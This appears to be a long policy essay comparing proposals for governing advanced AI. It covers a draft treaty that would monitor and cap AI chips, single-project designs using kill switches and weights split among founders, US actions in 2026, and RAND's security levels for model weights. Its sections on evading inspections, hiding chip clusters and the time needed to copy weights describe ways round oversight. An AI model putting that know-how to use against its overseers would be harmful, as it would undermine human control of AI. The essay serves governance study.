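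The dates in the last column come from a staged schedule. Officials would go to the biggest data centres on the first day to stop anyone from carrying chips away, then move on to smaller ones. Because most chips are in a few very large sites, officials would secure most of the world's computing power long before they had visited most of its clusters. The schedule does not quite match the treaty text, which allows 120 days for every covered cluster, while the appendix allows two years for the smallest.

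The notes at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggest a slower start. Governments would have 10 days to declare and centralise data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. This would give intelligence services time to expand their search, but also give a dishonest government time to hide chips. As a precedent, the drafters cite the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because the signatories could not reliably detect them.

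### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors would first determine whether chips are running an existing model (inference), which the draft treaty would mostly allow, or training a new one. With 2025 methods, training requires far more communication between chips than inference does. An operator could connect the chips with slow cables, which would be adequate for inference but make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors can check the cables by looking at them, which makes this one of the more convincing parts of the plan.

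Other methods include tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The operator would declare each computing job, and inspectors could rerun some of the jobs to check the results. For a monitored training run, inspectors would have supervised access to the code and data but could not take data out of the building. Under the November version, they would also check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list.

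If the supervising body decided it could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. The owner would therefore bear the burden of proof, which is unusual for private property but has some precedent in dangerous or sensitive industries. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses may not operate without a government inspector present.

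Many military and intelligence data centres have more than 16 H100-equivalents, and their owners will not want foreigners inside. The drafts allow lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites, with more reliance on automated equipment. This may be necessary to get signatures, but it would give inspectors the least access to the buildings where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

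### Following chips from the factory

Finding every existing chip would achieve little if factories kept supplying untracked new ones. Monitoring would therefore start where the chips are made and continue through testing, packaging and sale until someone installs them in a declared facility. A factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips.

The notes on production at If Anyone Builds It argue that monitoring chip production is feasible because TSMC makes most AI chips with one family of manufacturing processes, which probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that the chips need. Inspectors could also tell AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's own chip industry would make monitoring harder, because Chinese factories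 would need monitors too.

Taiwan complicates the diplomacy because the chipmaker TSMC is based there and Beijing does not recognise the island's government. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States. The drafters would copy that arrangement.

Member states could normally sell chips to one another but not to non-members. Sales of chipmaking equipment would face stricter review, even between members, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. A chip is useful for only a few years, but the factories would let that country make its own chips for much longer. If monitoring failed, governments could ban the production of new AI chips. The drafters prefer to keep the factories open because the chips have many harmless uses.

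### Shutting chips down by force

Gathering chips also makes them easier to disable, which the drafters count as an advantage. If the council found a breach, it could demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or require the offender to give up its AI hardware. The November version adds the possibility of a remote switch on the chips, which the council could use when it could not verify compliance.

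Both drafts also allow "protective actions". A member state with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would normally have to try sanctions and diplomacy first, explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was gone, and it could not keep any territory it took. The council would review the action afterwards, and the other members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

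The paper states that the plan depends on this threat, and cites the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025 as precedents. Those attacks hit a country without nuclear weapons. An airstrike on a data centre in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia, where the largest clusters are, is much less credible. Non-members could also be targets, although they would have promised nothing about how they would respond.

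A member could leave with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to surrender or disable its covered clusters and its chipmaking equipment. The drafters note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. A country leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep its chips and expel the inspectors.

It might not need them for long. If all 1.112 million H100-equivalents at SpaceX's Colossus 2 worked on one job at 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, they could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a little over five days. That is roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2025. Preparing a real run would add time, but other governments would still have little time to agree on a response.

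Destroying the chips and the factories would solve this problem, because a country starting from nothing might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decide against it because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and are optimistic that good monitoring, backed by governments willing to act, would be enough. They mention three weaker safeguards that they left out of the treaty text: switches that let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, chips that need regular permission from several countries, and data centres in third countries that could confiscate the hardware.

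### The complaint that the limit is too low

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 16 H100s, with 16-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, would take about 1,981 years. Using 8-bit numbers would cut this to about a thousand years. Runs of that size have not caused a catastrophe, so a limit that makes them take a thousand years looks excessive. The limit could be 64 chips instead. Even if better methods cut the necessary computation to a tenth, 64 chips would still need about 50 years to match the largest models of 2025.

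The drafters reply that they are trying to enforce a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, a threshold 500 times lower. Sixty-four H100s using 8-bit arithmetic would reach that total in six months. The disagreement is therefore about the training threshold, which determines the chip limit.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold slightly below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model. They would rather limit a model's abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they limit computation instead. They also wanted a margin for better algorithms. That is a reasonable way to choose a number if setting it too high would lead to extinction. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller or further off will object that the threshold is a guess and would ban a great deal of useful research.

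### Hidden chips

The whereabouts of some chips are already unknown. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. 100,000 would be enough for 6,250 clusters of 16 chips, each too small to need monitoring under the treaty. A government that gathered those 100,000 chips in one secret building could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 58 days.

The owner of several small clusters could not lawfully link them over the internet, because chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are. The drafts also forbid rotating chips between sites to avoid monitoring. Neither rule makes violations easier to detect. Training across distant machines already works for models of modest size, so both drafts would restrict research into improving it.

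Secret state projects are the harder case. Scher and colleagues think that large ones probably don't exist yet, and they want an agreement soon, before governments have a reason to build them. After that, finding secret projects would depend on spies, interviews and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum, and contracts that barred them from speaking would be void. Governments would have to open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours of a council decision, up to 20 times a year.

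Twenty-four hours is too short to empty a data centre of 10,000 chips with foreign officials at the exits and satellites overhead, but it could be long enough to switch off a few racks and delete the records. The plan therefore seems good at preventing a secret data centre on the scale of Colossus and much weaker against a secret cluster of a few hundred chips. How much that weakness matters depends on what someone can do with that many chips, which changes every year.

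### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite research by Ho and others, which found that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen to a third each year. If that continued, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three years to remain equally strict. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which the drafters think would be wrong even if it were possible.

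Progress can also be sudden. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation to about a seventh of what it had been. A similar discovery under the treaty could make legal clusters dangerous before the supervising body noticed.

In November 2026, OpenAI released its internal record of pretraining loss, providing new evidence on the pace of progress. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. On OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* scale, which tests models on the company's own code, GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

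In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's released models, with a bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier pace and just under one at the later pace.

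Loss falls when a developer uses better methods, but also when it uses more chips, which the treaty would stop. The faster fall in loss therefore doesn't show that the computation needed for a given ability is now falling seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation of the work. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of saved-up research and unused computing power at once.

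The measurement may also be partly to blame. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which could distort the comparison if the company did not correct for it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the graph is an artefact, but thezvi doubts it.

Of these explanations, gw's seems the most likely, since it fits the timing and doesn't require a sudden change in how research works. But it offers the treaty's drafters little reassurance, because two years of research taking effect within months is exactly the kind of jump they fear, whatever caused the delay. The treaty's supporters would need to know how much of the improvement would have happened on a fixed number of chips, and they can't determine that from the loss record.

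More direct evidence comes from Anthropic. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. These models are much more capable than those of 2025, whose largest training runs used about five times as much. A run of 10^26 FLOP would still take 200 years on 16 H100s. But if the compute required kept falling to a third each year, it would reach the treaty's 10^24 ceiling in a little over four years. It would take two years if the compute required fell to a tenth each year.

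The treaty is also vulnerable to improvements made after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902, yet IT之家 reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability. Most of that gain must have come from later training and letting the model reason for longer.

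Both drafts count later training towards their limits, and there is a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the treaty took effect. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them available for anyone to download. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could train one of these past the ceiling in about 73 days. The two-year figure applies only to the ban on training large models from scratch.

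### Limits on research

The drafters would also restrict AI research, because a cap on chips cannot keep working if algorithms keep improving. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but say they see no alternative. The website's version covers a very wide range of work, including any improvement to the methods behind leading models, training methods suited to consumer hardware, and approaches to AI other than machine learning. The November version narrows this to work that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine monitoring, and it explicitly permits research on applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. Both versions restrict the design of better AI chips, since more efficient ones would be easier to hide.

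The supervising body would decide which restricted research may continue under observation and which must stop. It would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so tracking most of the important people might be feasible. They cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

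That precedent is not very reassuring, partly because American courts have never settled whether the rule violates freedom of speech. Nuclear physicists also needed rare materials to use a secret, whereas a better training algorithm requires only a computer. The drafters concede that a few people with common hardware could pursue an entirely different approach to AI unnoticed. They expect the ban to work mainly because most researchers want legal, well-paid jobs and would move to other work. That would probably slow progress a great deal, and it might be enough if the remaining researchers were few and had little help.

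By late 2026, AI models could help a lot with superintelligence research. The draft treaty, written in 2025, lets people keep running existing models because its drafters judged that those models were not obviously capable enough to advance such research much. OpenAI has since reported that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, and it thinks many improvements to pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027. If the treaty took effect now, it would allow those recent models to keep running in monitored data centres, where someone could ask them to do the research that the treaty bans.

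Scher and colleagues write that if developers trained a model able to automate much of AI research before an agreement took effect, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Inspectors could no longer rely on slow cables, because the forbidden work would look like ordinary use. They would have to examine users' prompts and the models' outputs, and Scher and colleagues warn that such monitoring might become impossible as models improve.

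## Proposals for a single AI project

MIRI's draft treaty would stop everyone from building more capable AI. Other proposals would let one organisation carry on while the rest of the world stopped or fell behind. That organisation would hold the chips and weights, and also build the models and decide how to use them. Few people with comparable expertise would be left outside it to notice if it did the job badly.

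### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a treaty organisation that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Any country could join. Researchers would work at one heavily guarded site, cut off from the internet and preferably in a neutral country such as Singapore. They would undergo strict background checks, face prison for leaking secrets and promise not to join similar projects after leaving.

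Outside MAGIC, member governments would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same ceiling Scher and colleagues later chose. MAGIC would begin by experimenting with models at the level of GPT-4, which took twenty times that much computation to train. It would first try to build a provably safe system no more capable than existing ones, and would move on to stronger systems only if that worked. Otherwise it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

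Member countries would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to pass on. Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to observe the ban but few people to take part in the most sensitive research. They don't say how members would vote. This is a serious omission, because a government that had shut down its own leading AI projects would want to know who decides what MAGIC does next, particularly if none of its citizens were allowed inside the facility.

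The ban would rely at first on cloud providers, which would have to block forbidden training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues think this needs no new domestic monitoring because providers already track the size of customers' jobs. That looks optimistic, since a customer can split a job between several providers. Members would later add a directory of chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out.

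Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, added a middle band of training runs that companies could carry out only after giving regulators positive evidence of safety. They also proposed a "kill switch" for emergencies. At first, this would be little more than a direct line to AI developers and cloud providers, which officials could use to order them to halt a training run or withdraw a model. Officials would rehearse using it, for example by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

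Miotti and Wasil hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within twelve months of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In November 2024, an official US commission instead recommended a race to develop advanced AI.

### An American Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made 32 recommendations to Congress in its 2024 annual report. The first, MeriTalk reported, was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI and have the Pentagon help give it priority.

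Comparing a single AI project to the Manhattan Project does not settle who would hold the chips and weights. The government controlled almost everything in the Manhattan Project. Belfield recounts that officials paid for part of it from a trust account hidden from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president, and that its head, Leslie Groves, had first claim on scarce materials. A similar AI project would give the US government possession of the chips and weights and full authority over their use. Private developers might not be banned, but the government would have priority over them for every scarce resource.

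Belfield thinks a fully state-run project is very unlikely. Buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, seizing them without payment would meet fierce legal and political opposition, and the US government has had little practice running anything similar for decades.

The Manhattan Project is also a mixed precedent for secrecy. Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as evidence that a project can keep its purpose hidden even with 130,000 people working on it. It did keep the secret from the American public, but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, was spying for the Soviets, and Belfield notes that he was only one of many atomic spies. A project meant to stay ahead of a particular rival would gain little from keeping its secret only from the public.

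### Bringing in the allies

Belfield proposes his partnership partly in response to people who ask whether an American Manhattan Project for AI should include allies. He would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU countries, along with companies such as Nvidia, ASML, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would leave out China because the risk of espionage is too high.

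Belfield's closest model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with partner countries in three tiers. A country's tier reflected how much it paid, how much technology it received and how early it got aircraft. He acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

The allies' main protection against being ignored is that they could leave and withdraw their resources, such as ASML's machines and TSMC's factories. Belfield doubts that the threat would be fully credible, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence against China.

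The partnership would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, and manufacturers would sell to it first, or eventually only to it. It would therefore own and hold the best chips without confiscating any. Once it had moved on to newer chips, it could sell the old ones to licensed companies and public bodies in member countries. Outsiders could still train models legally, and private developers could either join the partnership or work with older hardware.

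Cost is one of Belfield's main reasons for pooling resources. He wrote in 2024 that a training run of 10^29 FLOP was possible by 2030. Few companies could afford such a run, which would take ten million H100s about 117 days at half their peak 8-bit speed. That many H100s would equal roughly half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

This argument has since weakened, and the case for one project now depends more on security and restraint than on cost. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a thousandth of that computation, and private companies have built enormous sites without funding from allied governments. A developer with last year's chips may also not be far behind. Belfield says that big improvements in algorithms would make his scenarios much less compelling.

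### Votes, switches and split weights

Intelsat, an international body founded in 1964, owned and ran a global satellite communications network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that Intelsat should be considered alongside the usual comparisons because satellites, like AI, were both commercially and strategically important.

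Members voted in proportion to their expected use of the network. The United States began with about 60% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% beyond the US share, which required the support of at least some Europeans. The requirement dropped to 8.5% on matters such as budgets and launches if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

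The United States promised to renegotiate in return for early control. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the US share of votes at 40%. The bargain made sense because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. A country that built AGI first might see its lead grow, and would then have little reason to give up control on schedule. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade for AI.

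Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a draft treaty for such a project. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan makes most of the chips but would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire companies to build the models. Countries that stayed out but observed the ban would get cheap access and a small share of the profits.

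The United States would have 52% of the shares, the other founders 15% and countries observing the ban 10%. Other governments and investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could usually make them alone. Releasing weights or changing a model's basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders.

The founders' consent is the more important safeguard. Private shareholders would not vote, so if they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone.

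The draft also gives the other founders physical ways to stop an American takeover. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

This is the most serious attempt in any of the four designs to control a custodian that cheats, but it depends on hardware that may not be ready. The model has to run on chips, and half of them would be on American soil, where someone with physical access might extract the keys. If any founder acting alone could use the switches, a hacker who broke into New Zealand's system could also shut down the whole project.

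| | MAGIC | US project on the Manhattan model | Belfield's partnership | Forethought's consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country that signs | The United States | The United States, its allies and leading companies | Nine founders; others may buy in |
| Who decides | Not specified | The US government | The US government, after consulting the others | The United States on most matters; six founders must agree on major ones |
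| Chips | One secure site | The government | Clusters in the United States | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
| Weights | The same site | The government | The project, perhaps with copies for licensed bodies | Encrypted and split among the founders |
| Outsiders | No training above 10^24 FLOP | Last in line for supplies | Older chips | No frontier training in member countries; other countries lose AI trade if they continue |

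### Racing, security and speed

With only one Western project, Western companies would no longer have to race each other. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts this but doubts the gain would be large. Governments can slow competing companies through regulation, and competitors have reasons to expose one another's mistakes and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Teams within a single project might also race each other.

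The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling chips could increase the American lead, which would give the project more time to slow down at a dangerous moment. The five American hyperscalers had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, eight times as many as OpenAI was using. But most of those chips were already in use for other work, so a project could not have taken them all without shutting down many services.

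Other effects would reduce the lead. China might pool its own chips, try harder to steal the weights or blockade Taiwan. A large project would probably be more bureaucratic and might try fewer ideas. People who want AI to develop slowly may consider that an advantage, but not if China continues at full speed.

A bigger lead also helps only if the government will use it to slow down. Forethought warned in 2024 that a government might find this politically hard after justifying its project by the need to beat China. Events in 2026 support the warning. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both backed proposals to pace the development of new models, but Trump rejected the idea, citing China, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A single project under that administration would probably have moved faster than its scientists wanted.

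Security is a better argument for centralising. RAND grades protection of model weights from one to five, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a capable state requires level four or five, where staff might have to work in windowless rooms, leave their phones outside and get permission to attend foreign conferences. Belfield expects companies to reject these restrictions unless the government also imposes them on competitors, because the restrictions would drive away researchers and slow the work.

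But the government could demand or provide such security at three companies as well as at one. Forethought adds that a single project would be a more tempting target and might attract serious attacks sooner, before its defences were ready. A single project would, however, have fewer security systems to defend, though not necessarily fewer employees or buildings.

Forethought tentatively concluded in 2024 that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power and make a coup easier. Its 2026 proposal tentatively favours an international project. The two positions are compatible if other countries can restrain the host, which depends largely on whether the switches and split weights would work.

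### What Washington did in 2026

The US government had not adopted any of these designs by December 2026. TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports that Trump flatly said no when TIME asked him about nationalising the leading AI laboratories. His administration has instead sought earlier access to models, considered buying shares and obtained promises from companies.

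Under an executive order of 2 June, the government asks developers to show it their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version, which had a 90-day review period, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks objected. A second directive, on 5 June, is meant to get the best models to soldiers and intelligence officers.

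Brown points out in *Do You Trust the Government to Control AI?* that the review is voluntary and that the order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing. But in June the government suspended access to two Claude models under a separate order.

Also on 5 June, Trump said his team would "look into" giving the public a stake in AI companies. In July, Altman reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI and suggested that other AI companies contribute similar stakes to a public fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). Anthropic had held no such talks at that point. Asked in the TIME interview whether he would take stakes in either company, Trump said, "I might."

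The likely model is the Intel deal, in which the government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the shares and got no seat on the board. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking in the autumn. Such a stake could make the public richer without giving officials any say over a training run.

Senator Bernie Sanders's plan would impose a one-time tax of 50% on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares, and put government appointees on their boards. The companies' engineers would still hold the model weights. With half the votes, the government could block shareholder proposals, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass one and direct a company.

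Government shareholding has drawbacks even when it brings no control. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicts that foreigners would distrust a company partly owned by Washington, much as Americans distrust Huawei. The government would also be regulating companies it profits from. It had stakes in 41 businesses by late 2026, and in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. Trump has also considered a stake in the chip designer Nvidia, but that would give the government no claim on the chips Nvidia has already sold.

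On 29 September, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the name Trump now prefers for AI). They agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking in unintended ways, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. The accord appears to have no legal force.

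Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Emil Michael of the Pentagon, who opposes government stakes in AI companies. The Force coordinates policy and has 120 days to report on risks and what the government should do, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that nothing published by then gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord.

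The Italian newspaper il Giornale compares the Force to the Manhattan Project because both put a new technology under the national security leadership. The two have little else in common, since Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had laboratories and factories, while Clayton's task is to write a report.

| Step | Possession | Title | Access | Use authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | No change | No change | Government sees new models early if the company agrees | No change |
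| Directive of 5 June | No change | No change | More for soldiers and intelligence officers | Government sets rules for its own use |
| Intel-style stake | No change | A minority shareholding | No change | None without a board seat |
| Sanders's plan | No change | Half the shares | No automatic access | Votes and board seats |
| September accord | No change | No change | Some for outside auditors | Companies limit themselves voluntarily |
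| Super Intelligence Force | No change | No change | No change | Advice and coordination only |
| Full nationalisation | Government, for whatever the company holds | Government | Government decides | Government |

### Taking over the companies

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the government should take the AI companies without compensating their owners. He objects that a few unaccountable men control something they themselves describe as potentially catastrophic, and he cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Without access to the laboratories, outsiders cannot tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to attract investors. Ackerman thinks the present owners should not be in charge in either case.

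This is a strong argument for letting outsiders in but a weaker one for confiscation. Ackerman also worries that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, and nationalisation would hand their models to that state. Brown makes a related point about Sanders's plan, which is that only a government can order every company to build a surveillance tool.

The Defense Production Act, which Ackerman proposes using, may not be suitable either. Belfield describes the Act as putting government orders ahead of other orders, which is a doubtful basis for taking ownership.

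In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" forms such as shareholdings. He writes that firms in a market find out which ideas work through trial and error, whereas officials would pick firms and technologies for political reasons. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

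The best reply is that trial and error works badly when one error could be irreversible. A tax cannot stop a dangerous training run, and a general rule can do so only if somebody knows about the run in time. Five companies also own most of the world's AI computing power, so the present market is not especially decentralised. Futurism reported in March 2026 that Altman had said AGI might be better as a government project, though he thought it unlikely.

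Both sides can find support in Intelsat's history. The telephone company AT&T had planned a satellite system that would mainly have served rich countries. The US government insisted on a different technology, and Intelsat covered every inhabited continent within five years. Later, regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001. Political direction got a new network built quickly, and competition did more to improve it afterwards. Which lesson applies to AI depends largely on whether it is more dangerous to build it badly or slowly, and Thierer says much less about the danger of building it badly.

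Nationalising a laboratory would also yield less than Ackerman might expect. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a government that seized either company would get its weights, software and chip rental contracts. The researchers could also resign.

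## Where frontier model weights are kept

The leading AI companies rent most of their chips, so a government that took over one of these companies would find most copies of its weights in other companies' buildings. Those other companies have the machines, but the AI company owns the weights and decides who may use the model. The weights are kept there because a model is useful only where there are chips to run it, not because anyone designed this as a custody arrangement.

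### Copying a terabyte

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and its developer stores each as one byte. A thief inside the data centre finds a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary equipment there:

10^12 weights × 1 byte = 10^12 bytes, or 1 terabyte

10^12 bytes × 8 = 8 × 10^12 bits

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds, or 13 minutes 20 seconds

At two bytes per weight, copying takes 27 minutes. The file would also fit on a portable drive.

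A terabyte is still a lot of data to move unnoticed, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts the file's size as an advantage for the defender. If the only line out of the building carried 1 megabit per second, stealing a terabyte would take 93 days. But that line could carry only about 20,000 words a second, enough for 2,000 customers receiving ten words a second each. This limit would suit a model used by a few researchers but would be far too low for one with hundreds of millions of users.

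Serving customers also requires many copies of the weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them, or 16 in practice, because servers usually hold eight. A company that devoted 100,000 H100s to this model would run 6,250 copies at once, probably in several cities.

Thieves want the weights file because it saves them nearly all the expense of developing a model. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, while producing a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model cost less than half a cent. The defender's main advantage is that few employees need to read the file. Most can work through an interface that lets them use the model but not copy it.

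### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry for the 2024 report. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND then defined five levels of protection, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

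*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applied the same scale to the know-how behind the models. The last column of the table lists the measures this would add.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Added measures to protect know-how |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Normal good practice in the industry |
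| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Formal rules on who may see what, insider-threat programmes, divided networks |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on travel and communication |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | The same, with information divided more strictly |

No company publishes its security level. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guesses that most leading laboratories are finishing level two or settling into level three, and that a few may have begun work on level four. If this one person's estimate is right, laboratories have improved since 2024, when by Belfield's account none had reached level three, but a determined state could still steal most of the weights.

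Two well-known leaks happened without such an attacker. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023 and one of Mistral's models in early 2024, both after the developer had given copies to outsiders. RAND counts at least one of these leaks, and arguably both, as the irreversible loss of one of the best models of its time.

Level five is still a research project. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn it into a standard companies could adopt, while the laboratories' own security teams try to improve protection without slowing development. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think levels four and five might need help from the national security agencies.

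### Making companies meet a standard

A company bears the full cost of guarding its weights but only part of the harm if someone steals them, so it will probably spend too little. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, studies seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then sketches three regimes for AI and compares them with self-regulation.

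| Approach | Who is covered | Main checks | Penalty for failing | Security achieved, by RAND's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Every developer of high-risk models | Inspections, audits and government attempts to break in | Fines, suspension of operations | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Outside assessors, regular scans | Loss of authorisation | Medium |
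| Industry certification | Developers that join | Outside auditors, an industry committee | Loss of the certificate | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody is obliged | None in common | None | Low |

Only the first approach is designed to withstand attacks by states, but it would need an act of Congress and is the most expensive for companies. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one approach for all circumstances, but they say that strict government standards may be warranted if frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe. That seems right, since a voluntary certificate won't make a company put its researchers in shielded rooms and restrict their travel.

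In all four, the company would keep its weights. The government would set the conditions of custody without becoming the custodian.

### The order of 12 June

In June 2026 the US government went further and decided who could use a particular model. In April, Anthropic had given a limited group of companies and institutions a model called Mythos, warning that its skill at finding software flaws made a wider release too risky. On 9 June it released two versions of a successor. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for vetted organisations that defend computer systems. About 200 firms were in the Mythos 5 programme, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

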